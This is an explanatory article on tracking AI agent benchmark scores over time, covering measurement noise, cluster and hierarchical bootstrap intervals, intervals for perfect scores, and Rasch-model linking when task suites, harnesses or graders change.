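# Monitoring AI agent evaluations over time: recalibration, bootstrap uncertainty and drift

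## What does an agent's score measure, and why does it change?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take many steps and use tools towards a goal, such as repairing a program or interviewing a job applicant. Developers, customers and government institutes evaluate agents by giving them tasks and measuring how often they succeed. The score is usually a single percentage, which people use to choose a model to deploy and to judge whether an update helped.

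Because agents change quickly, people repeat the evaluation and track the percentages over time. The score can change because the agent has changed, or because people have repaired or replaced the tasks, software and graders used to measure it. Monitoring evaluations over time largely means working out how much of a change in the score is due to the agent.

### From a task to a percentage

One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench is a public *task suite*, which is a fixed, versioned collection of tasks. The agent does these tasks by typing commands into a computer, and they involve writing and debugging code, configuring systems, and recovering when something breaks. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts for each task in the Terminal-Bench format: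 a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment), a set of tests, and a reference solution.

To act on the instruction, the model needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and limits its time and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Claude Code provides most of the harness here, and a second program, Harbor, runs the whole procedure. The Terminal-Bench team allows the agent eight hours per task.

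An *attempt* is one run of the agent on one task. A *grader* turns the attempt into a score, and can be a set of tests, a person or another model. In Harbor, a test script must write a number to a file. The Terminal-Bench team introduced a set-up with version 3.0 that copies the agent's work into a separate container when the attempt ends and runs the tests there, which prevents many ways of cheating.

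An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. The run command on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard specifies five attempts. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from one of the benchmark's supporters, gives Claude Code with Opus 5.5 a score of 64.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points either way for run-to-run variation. That score matches 214 passes in 330 attempts, or five attempts at each of 66 tasks. The whole run cost about $4,700.

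### The measurement model

A simple equation keeps the parts of such a number apart:

**observed score = the agent's true state + the effect of the instrument + sampling noise**

or, for an evaluation at time *t*, *Y*ₜ = *θ*ₜ + *m*ₜ + *ε*ₜ.

The *true state* θ, which nobody observes, is the success rate that the agent, with its current settings, would average over endless attempts on a reference version of the evaluation. The *effect of the instrument* m is how much the tasks, harness and graders in use raise or lower the score compared with that reference version. *Sampling noise* ε is the random variation in the score when the same agent repeats the same evaluation. If the evaluator draws a new sample of tasks or user sessions each time, ε also includes the variation from that sampling.

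Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use a version of this equation for an agent that human raters score. Their instrument term is rater severity, the amount by which one rater marks the same work lower than another, weighted by the share of the work each rater scored. The noise in their average has variance σ²/*n* for *n* rated sessions, so rating more sessions shrinks it. The rater term does not shrink with *n*, so a firm that doubles its sample but keeps an unusually strict rater gets a more precise average that is still skewed by that rater's severity.

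Between two dates the equation becomes

*Y*₂ − *Y*₁ = (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) + (*m*₂ − *m*₁) + (*ε*₂ − *ε*₁).

The equation has one known number on the left and three unknowns on the right. Repeated attempts give an estimate of the size of the noise. Separating the first two terms requires something that stays the same across both dates, such as a set of tasks, an old agent or a rater. The scale also has no absolute zero, because adding five points to every *m* and subtracting five from every *θ* would leave all the scores unchanged. An evaluator can therefore hope to learn only how agents compare on a common instrument.

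The equation is an approximation, because a change of instrument rarely affects all agents equally. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the repairs raised the score of Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 from 58% to 70.1%. The same model in Terminus 2, a plain harness that the benchmark's makers supply, rose only from 62.9% to 63.8%. Claude Code therefore went from about five points behind to about six points ahead. Across 19 agents, however, Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* found that the repairs hardly changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). A single correction for all agents thus seems good enough for a rough ordering, but risky for comparing two particular agents.

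### A fall from 62% to 58%

If an agent scored 62% in spring and scores 58% in autumn, it may have got worse, but not necessarily. An agent can also change without its score moving. In March and April 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying model had not changed, but Anthropic had altered the product around it three times. The first change lowered the default amount of reasoning so that the interface would stop appearing to freeze. A later instruction to be less wordy made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem.

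Many firms build their agents on a vendor's model. Zhang and Esposito point out that the vendor can change what it serves without changing the model's name.

The agent's surroundings may have changed instead. Tasks that use the internet depend on outside software, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports nine tasks whose outside dependencies changed after release. An unchanged agent then faced a different test. A deployed agent's surroundings also include its users, so a support agent will fail more often if customers start bringing harder problems. These two cases belong in different terms of the equation. A test suite should stay fixed, so a changed web page is a fault in the instrument. A firm wants to know how well its agent serves its current customers, so a new mix of customers changes the true state.

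An agent's score can change because the benchmark's tasks changed. An agent that solves 46 of 74 tasks scores 62%. If the maintainers remove seven tasks that every current agent solves, the same agent solves 39 of 67 and scores 58%. Real revisions can have much larger effects. Claude Code with the model Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0.

An agent's score also depends on its harness and the computer it runs on. When Buchanan and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model in Terminus 2 instead of OpenAI's Codex harness, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the drop came from the time limit rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same model, harness and tasks with six different allowances of computing resources.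 The agent scored 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and any change in the success rate was within the noise. Beyond that point, they made the test easier. The agent could finish things that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages, and its success rate rose by almost 4 more points.

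A change of harness can count as a change in the agent or in the instrument, depending on the question. A customer who wants to know how well a product like Claude Code works should treat its software as part of the agent. An evaluator who runs several models in Terminus 2 to compare them is using Terminus 2 as part of the instrument.

An agent's score also depends on the grader. In Zhang and Esposito's data, two reviewers of the same batches of job interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one arrived, the raw trend of an improving agent flattened. Automatic graders can also misjudge work. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL, so they could reject work that followed the instructions.

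Finally, a score may change by chance alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (a setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of each token) ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One unchanged agent scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. Randomness remained even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory remove it, because the systems that serve models introduce small numerical differences. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and produced quite different solutions.

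The margin on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard suggests similar caution. If two independent readings each have a margin of 3.1 points, their difference has a margin of about 4.4 (3.1 × √2), so a fall from 62% to 58% is within it. What such margins cover depends heavily on how evaluators compute them, often with bootstrap intervals that redraw the data at random many times. Several of these causes can also act together, so a score may stay flat if the agent improves while the grader becomes stricter.

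### The ChatGPT study of 2023 and what followed

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. With the extra formatting around the code removed, however, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%, so whether GPT-4 had become worse or better at programming depended on the grading rule.

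The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reported a further test on 500 composites. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", and neither did the divisions. The essay concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, with no evidence of a loss of capability. The fall from 84% to 51% comes from the revised study, which includes composites, so the essay's objection does not fully refute it. But the study drew its composites at random, which lets in many even numbers, while the essay excluded any number with a factor below 30. This difference may well explain much of the disagreement, and it shows how much a claim about a model can depend on the choice of test questions.

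Later work mostly added ways to check the measurement method. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies by chance, and Zhang and Esposito separated the raters' effect on the score from the agent's. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviewed studies of behavioural change in deployed models since 2023 and found none that reported the smallest change it could detect. His procedure starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should show no difference. He then trained models on known proportions of harmful advice to see how strongly the measurements responded, and concluded that the procedure could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

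Kaplan found that a model that reasons before answering showed almost no change in its answers until 90% of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. The "true state" that a score measures therefore depends on the agent's settings, and an evaluator who doesn't record them doesn't know what was measured. Kaplan tested two small models answering questions in a chat, so the size of the effect in agents is still unknown.

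### Two programmes that repeat evaluations

Some organisations repeat an evaluation to track the capability of successive models, running each new model on a test suite. Terminal-Bench is used this way, as are the time horizons of the research group METR, which measure capability by the length of task an agent can complete. Evaluators try to keep the suite the same, but they eventually have to change it because models come to solve most of the tasks. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both run in Claude Code, was 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points on version 3.0.

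Other organisations track one deployed agent, such as the job interviewer that Zhang and Esposito studied, to see whether it still works reliably. The evaluator usually scores a sample of real sessions. Unlike the tasks in a test suite, these sessions are never repeated, so a batch of unusually difficult ones can look like a decline in the agent's reliability. The scores can also become outdated, because the agent and its users may change between batches.

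The two programmes need different numbers even from the same data. In one combination that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Someone asking what the model can do has reason to look at the 52.9%. A firm whose customers get one attempt each should care about the average and about how few tasks the agent finishes reliably.

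El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, make a related distinction between tests that a builder runs to check that a change broke nothing, where the direction of the score matters more than its level, and rankings or assessments of capability. They blame much of the current confusion about benchmarks on treating these purposes as interchangeable. That seems right for monitoring too. A suite that its maintainers revise every few months may be excellent for ranking new models but nearly useless for tracking whether one product has got worse.

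### Recalibration and confidence

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means how well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Recalibrating an evaluation* instead means re-estimating the scores, or the scale they are on, after the tasks, harness, graders or statistical model have changed. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other, so an agent's confidence can be well calibrated even when its spring and autumn scores are on incompatible scales.

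## How is a bootstrap interval computed, and what does it cover?

An evaluator can estimate the noise in a score from a single round of attempts, usually with the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The evaluator randomly resamples the data many times, recomputes the score each time, and computes an interval from the spread of the results. The main difficulty is choosing what to resample, because that choice determines which kind of random variation the interval covers.

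### The basic procedure

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and passes 30, for a score of 60%. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Draw 50 results at random from the 50 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next. Some tasks turn up two or three times, and just over a third do not turn up at all.
2. Compute the score of the redrawn set, which might be 56% or 64%.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, often 10,000.
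4. Sort the recomputed scores and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval, here from 46% to 74%.

The bootstrap treats the 50 tasks as a stand-in for the larger pool they came from. Scores from resamples of these tasks should vary around 60% about as much as scores from fresh samples would vary around the true value. If the method works, about 95% of intervals computed this way from separate evaluations will contain the true value. Statisticians call this proportion the interval's *coverage* and usually use it to judge whether a method can be trusted.

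For a plain percentage, a formula gives the same interval as the bootstrap. The *standard error*, the typical distance between a score and the true value, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 60% gives 46% to 74%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought such formulas from other experimental sciences to language model evaluations, most of which were then reported without error bars. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, as is often the case in agent evaluations. METR, for instance, fits a curve to an agent's results to estimate the agent's time horizon, and bootstraps the whole calculation.

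### Why attempts on one task are not independent evidence

When an agent has attempted each task several times, a bootstrap that resamples from the pool of all attempts can give an interval that is too narrow. Suppose an agent always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half. Eight attempts per task then give no more information than one, but the pooled bootstrap counts them as eight times as much data and makes the interval almost three times narrower than with one attempt per task.

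Most agents are less predictable than that, but their attempts at the same task still tend to have similar results. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for the agent just described and 0 if every task is equally hard. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates between 0.30 and 0.77 on two benchmarks, GAIA (reasoning with tools) and FRAMES (finding and combining documents), with most agents run 64 times per question. A pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, gave 0.48.

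The remedy is to redraw whole tasks, keeping all the attempts on each task together. Statisticians call this a *cluster bootstrap*. *ClawsBench* uses it for all its intervals. So does *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), whose agents attempted 15 tasks five times each. Intervals computed by redrawing single attempts would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower.

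Tasks can resemble each other too. A suite may contain five versions of one puzzle, or ten repairs to the same program, and an agent that can do one will probably do the rest. Such a group is a *task family*. A *hierarchical bootstrap* redraws at every level:

1. Draw as many families as the suite has, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as it has, with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw as many attempts as the agent made, with replacement.
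4. Recompute the score, repeat, and take the percentiles as before.

METR uses this version for its time horizons.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and an agent attempts each one eight times. Its true success rate is 90% on half of the tasks and 30% on the other half, so its true average is 60%. Two variances determine how uncertain the measured score is.

The variance *within* tasks comes from the agent passing a task on one attempt and failing it on the next. For a task with success rate *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the easy tasks and 0.21 for the hard ones. The average, σ²_w, is 0.15. The variance *between* tasks comes from some tasks being harder than others. Every task's success rate is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so σ²_b is 0.3², or 0.09.

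For *n* tasks with *T* attempts each, in families of *m* tasks whose success rates have correlation ρ, the standard error is

SE = √( (σ²_b / *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] + σ²_w / (*nT*) ).

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Leslie Kish described it in 1965. An evaluator who cares only about these 100 tasks drops the whole first term, because the tasks will be the same next time. The last row of the table assumes 20 families of five tasks, with a correlation of 0.5.

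| What the evaluator assumes | Calculation | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks are fixed | √(0.15/800) | 1.4 points | ±2.7 |
| All 800 attempts are independent (wrong) | √(0.6 × 0.4/800) | 1.7 points | ±3.4 |
| The tasks are a sample from a larger pool | √(0.09/100 + 0.15/800) | 3.3 points | ±6.5 |
| The tasks come in 20 families of five | √(0.09/100 × 3 + 0.15/800) | 5.4 points | ±10.5 |

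The figure of 1.7 points is too large if the tasks are fixed and too small if they are a sample. It would be right for an evaluation in which the agent attempts 800 unrelated tasks once each. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this pooled formula for confidence intervals, but give the correct one, with separate terms for tasks and attempts, two pages later. Miller had warned against pooling a year earlier.

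In practice, evaluators don't know the true success rates, but they don't need them. Miller recommends averaging the attempts on each task and treating the 100 averages as the data. In the example, those averages have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and dividing by √100 gives the standard error of 3.3 points.

Each sound row of the table also has its own bootstrap. For fixed tasks, the evaluator keeps every task and redraws only the attempts within it. For a sample of tasks, the evaluator redraws whole tasks, and for a sample of families, whole families. *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) gives a general version of this rule. When the same individuals are measured repeatedly, one should redraw the individuals and keep each individual's measurements together. When people are sampled within a set of countries, one should keep the countries and redraw the people within them.

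The full hierarchical bootstrap gives somewhat wider intervals than those in the table. In the example with families, its standard error would be about 5.9 points instead of 5.4. The differences between family averages already include some random variation from the tasks and attempts inside each family, and redrawing those tasks and attempts adds that variation a second time. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) reports simulations of the extreme case, where all the data points are independent. The method's error bars were roughly 1.4 times as wide as those of other methods, about what counting the same variance twice would produce (√2 ≈ 1.41).

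The hierarchical bootstrap's extra width can still be useful. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a text classifier with several texts from each author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and those from the hierarchical bootstrap did so 94.7% of the time. With only about three texts per author, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary. Agent evaluations with three to eight attempts per task look more like the case with few texts, so redrawing whole tasks or families seems a sensible default. A cautious evaluator can use the hierarchical bootstrap and accept wider intervals.

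### The same tasks tomorrow, or new tasks?

Estimating how an agent would score if it repeated the same tasks requires a different interval from estimating how it would score on new tasks. In the example, the interval for new tasks is more than twice as wide, even without task families. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They compared 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* on the work points out that two models can differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

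The two margins can differ widely on real agent benchmarks. The 3.1-point margin for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers only run-to-run variation. If it is a 95% margin, the formula above implies a margin of nearly 10 points for new tasks of the same kind, even if the 66 tasks are unrelated.

Run-to-run variation can also be smaller than a pooled formula predicts. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 ten times on the same 500 tasks, its scores averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Treating the 500 results of one run as independent draws would predict a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Such a difference is expected when many tasks are solved nearly always or nearly never, since the results on those tasks vary little between runs.

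Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the questions in most evaluations matter only as a sample of some underlying ability, so an error bar that ignores the choice of questions is misleading. In his example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeated runs would always show the same gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

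That argument is convincing for claims about how capable a model is, but weaker for a firm that runs the same suite every month to check whether an update broke something. If the tasks, harness and grader stay the same, a change in the score beyond run-to-run noise means the agent has changed, whether or not the tasks represent any other tasks. The firm needs the wider interval only if it also claims that customers will notice the change.

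If the score in the 100-task example falls from 62% to 58% between two rounds, the strength of the evidence for a real change depends on whether both rounds used the same tasks. If they did, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 × √2, or 1.9 points, and a margin of 3.8 points, so the fall is just large enough to count as evidence of a change. If the second round used 100 new tasks, the margin is 9.1 points, and the fall is very weak evidence of one. A firm that tests every week needs stricter limits, because repeated comparisons produce more false alarms.

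An evaluator with results on the same tasks in both rounds can also use a *paired* comparison to assess whether the change would extend to similar tasks. The evaluator computes the change on each task from spring to autumn, then bootstraps the 100 changes. Most of the variation in difficulty cancels, because a hard task is hard in both rounds. The margin stays close to 3.8 points if the change is about the same size on every task, and grows if the agent got much worse on a few tasks and better on others.

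Wang measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

For estimating performance on new tasks, more tasks are therefore better than more attempts. In the 100-task example, even infinitely many attempts would only lower the standard error from 3.3 to 3.0 points. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a budget of 400 attempts when between-task variance is five times within-task variance. Spreading those attempts over 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%. But extra attempts help a great deal when an evaluator is tracking one agent on a fixed suite, where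 no tasks can be added. In Miller's 198-question example, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Too few families

A bootstrap that resamples families uses the families in the suite to estimate how much families vary. If the suite has only a handful of families, this estimate is based on little data, and the bootstrap's intervals are too narrow.

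Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. When each problem came from a different template, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets. When the problems were 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so two models of equal ability could differ by 10 points by chance. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10. Resampling whole templates raised coverage with 10 templates, but only to 85%.

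Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Bjarnason and colleagues used, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. The cluster bootstrap covered the true value 91% of the time when the 40 tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, its coverage was zero because every redraw contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. Ignoring the repositories and treating the tasks as independent gave 83% coverage in that case. That mistake did less damage than the cluster bootstrap because tasks from one repository are only weakly correlated (about 0.04, against 0.74 for variants of one template).

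Qiu's solution is to compute an ordinary interval and multiply its width by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from earlier evaluations. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets of both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the published results of ten other agents were enough to plan for a typical new one, and results from three were nearly as good. This is convenient for monitoring, since every past round supplies data for the next. The correction failed for estimates of the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage on the most concentrated sets was only 76%. The correlation also differs from agent to agent, so one agent's value may not suit another.

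A simpler partial correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with the larger value from Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for estimating the variance from few groups. For 20 families, the multiplier is 2.09, and the margin in the last row of the table grows from 10.5 to 11.2 points.

### Perfect scores

The bootstrap also fails when an agent passes every attempt. If an agent succeeds in all 60 attempts, every redraw consists of 60 successes, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The standard formula gives the same interval because the standard error, √(1 × 0 / 60), is zero. Yet an agent that fails one time in 50 would pass all 60 attempts about 30% of the time.

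An agent with failure rate *f* passes 60 independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *f*)⁶⁰. This probability drops to 5% when *f* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

Perfect scores are only the clearest case. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and found that both the bootstrap and the standard formula produce intervals that are too narrow. With 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Anglin found the bootstrap particularly erratic at high success rates, which matters for a deployed agent that rarely fails. Miller's formulas assume many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept those formulas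 for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using them below a few hundred, and most agent suites are that small.

Several other intervals work better and cost almost nothing to compute:

- The *exact* interval, also named after Clopper and Pearson, contains every success rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising. Its coverage is never below 95%, at the price of being wider than necessary. After 60 successes its two-sided version allows a failure rate of up to 6.0%.
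- The *Wilson* interval uses a normal approximation, but computes the noise from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one. It is (*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96. It also gives an upper limit of 6.0%.
- A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior belief about the success rate and updates it. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the belief after *S* successes and *F* failures follows a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. After 60 successes the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.9%.
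- Anglin's modified bootstrap adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before redrawing. Some redraws then contain failures, and the upper limit comes out at about 4.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single percentage. With 60 attempts, a flat prior makes little difference to the Bayesian interval, although a common objection is that the prior is arbitrary. People monitoring an agent may be tempted to use its good record as the prior instead. That narrows the interval if nothing has changed, but it also makes a recent decline harder to see.

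All these calculations assume independent attempts. If the 60 successes come from five attempts at each of 12 tasks, and the agent always passes or always fails a given task, the evaluator has only 12 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks that the agent fails is then 22%. The true bound lies between 5% and 22%, but the evaluator cannot estimate where, because results with no failures have no variation from which to estimate the correlation between attempts at the same task.

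For clustered results with at least some failures, Bowyer and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. It was the only method they tried that reached the right coverage at every sample size, though they tested it on data simulated from the same model. Anglin has since found a simpler method, in which the evaluator divides the number of attempts by the design effect to get an effective sample size, corrects it for the small number of clusters, and puts the result into the Wilson formula. In her simulations, this gave coverage close to 95%.

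### What redrawing cannot show

All of these methods estimate the sampling noise (ε in the measurement equation). They don't capture the instrument's effect, because it is the same in every redraw.

Suppose a grader rejects one correct solution in 20 because its tests are too strict. An agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time will score about 57%. Bootstrap samples are drawn from these same grades, so the interval will center near 57%, and with enough attempts it will exclude 60%. If a grader is instead inconsistent, passing the same work one time and failing it the next, repeated attempts will capture this as extra noise, as long as the grader judges each attempt independently. Detecting a lasting bias requires checking the grades against another source.

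Wrong task labels have the same effect. A correct agent would fail all eight attempts at the Terminal-Bench task whose tests checked for output from the wrong database system, and a bootstrap cannot distinguish that task from one that is too hard. If the suite also records each task's difficulty, or the time a person needs for it, errors in those records affect any score computed from them.

The statistical model can be wrong too. An evaluator who bootstraps a fitted curve fits the same type of curve to every resample, so the interval shows how much the answer depends on the data but not how much it depends on the type of curve. Measuring that requires fitting other types of curve. This is why METR examines its choice of curve and the errors in its task lengths separately from its bootstrap intervals.

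Finally, the suite may not resemble the work that people want to know about. The wider intervals account only for new tasks drawn from the same hypothetical pool in the same way. If a suite consists of short, tidy programming problems with automatic tests, each of its 10,000 resamples will contain only such problems. The resulting interval may be excellent for that kind of work, but a firm whose agent answers customers would have to collect a sample of its own sessions.

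## How is a score recalibrated when tests, software or graders change?

A bootstrap interval describes the noise in one version of an evaluation. When the tasks, harness or grader change, an evaluator also has to estimate how much the change shifted the scores before comparing new scores with old ones.

### Why suites have to change

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A benchmark is saturated when most current agents nearly complete it, and further improvement then barely changes their scores. If an update multiplies an agent's odds of success by 2.7, a score of 50% rises to 73%, but a score of 95% rises only to 98%.

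Once a task and its solution are online, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the agent can then pass by recalling the solution. Other tasks turn out to be broken, like the 28 that the Terminal-Bench team repaired, or break later when outside software changes.

A series of scores that ignores such revisions is misleading. If Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 were treated as one series, Claude Code with Fable 5 would appear to lose 50 points even though the agent had not changed. Gradually adding problems to a benchmark can also distort comparisons, but less visibly. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that its maintainers keep extending. Newer models attempted all 1,055 problems, but older ones attempted only 713 or 880. If the later problems are harder, comparing plain averages understates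 the newer models' lead.

### Four remedies

The most direct way to recalibrate a score is to rerun old agents on the new suite, as METR did when it changed its tasks and software. All the agents then take the same test, so comparing them doesn't require a statistical model. But reruns can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for one run of one model on its benchmark of puzzle games. Reruns may also be impossible once vendors retire old models.

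Keeping some old tasks in the new suite as anchors takes much less extra work, because new agents attempt them anyway. Results on the anchors show how much harder the rest of the new suite is. But anchors are the oldest tasks, so they are the most likely to have leaked or become too easy. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping anchors private and choosing them from the whole range of difficulty.

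An evaluator can also temporarily run the old and new versions side by side on current agents. This suits a change of harness or grader, where the tasks stay the same, and also a firm with only one agent. It doubles the cost during the overlap, and the resulting score conversion may not hold for agents that were not included.

Finally, the evaluator can start a new series and not compare scores across the break. This loses the trend, but it is the right choice when the new suite measures something different, such as hours-long projects instead of single commands. It is also the only choice once the old suite, its agents and its anchors are all gone, so an evaluator should plan the overlap before retiring any of them.

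### Linking two scales with the Rasch model

Anchors give a conversion between two suites, but percentages are awkward units for it. A step from 95% to 98% and a step from 50% to 73% can reflect the same improvement. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that avoids this problem. In it, an agent's chance of passing a task depends only on the agent's ability *A* minus the task's difficulty *D*:

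P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*A* − *D*)).

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%.

Like the scale of the measurement equation, this one has no absolute zero. The fitting software sets one by convention, for example by making the average difficulty of the suite zero. If the new suite is harder, its zero marks a harder level, and the same agent gets a lower number. Linking removes this shift:

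1. Fit the model to the old results, and separately to the new results.
2. Average the difficulty of the anchor tasks in each fit. Suppose they average 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The anchors look easier in the new fit because the tasks around them are harder.
3. Subtract the new average from the old one: 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5.
4. Add 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. An agent with an ability of 1.1 moves to 1.6.

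The agent's predicted success on any task stays the same, because its ability and the task's difficulty shift by the same amount. On an average anchor, for example, the gap between ability and difficulty is 1.1 − (−0.3) = 1.4 before linking and 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 afterwards, so the predicted chance of passing is 80% both times.

The evaluator can also convert the result back into a percentage on the old suite by predicting the agent's success on each old task and averaging the predictions. If the old suite had three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0.2 and 1.4, an agent at 1.6 would be expected to score 76%. Without the link, the evaluator would use 1.1 and predict 68%.

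The shift of 0.5 is an estimate. Each anchor gives a slightly different shift, partly from noise and partly because some tasks became easier or harder relative to the others. With 10 anchors whose shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.4/√10, or 0.13. For an agent scoring near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points.

All linked scores share this error. If the true shift is 0.6, every new agent's score is 0.1 too low. Comparisons among the new agents are unaffected, but every comparison between a new and an old agent is off by the same amount, so averaging over more agents does not reduce the error. Suppose each agent's ability has its own standard error of 0.2. The difference between the average of 20 new agents and the average of 20 old ones would have a standard error of 0.06 with a perfect link, and 0.14 with this one. Link errors also accumulate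 over revisions. After four revisions with independent errors of this size, the newest scores have a link error of 0.25 relative to the oldest.

An ordinary bootstrap of the new results misses the uncertainty in the shift because it treats the shift as known. The evaluator should also resample the anchors and re-estimate the shift each time. Ten anchors from one task family provide less information than ten unrelated ones because results within a family tend to be correlated.

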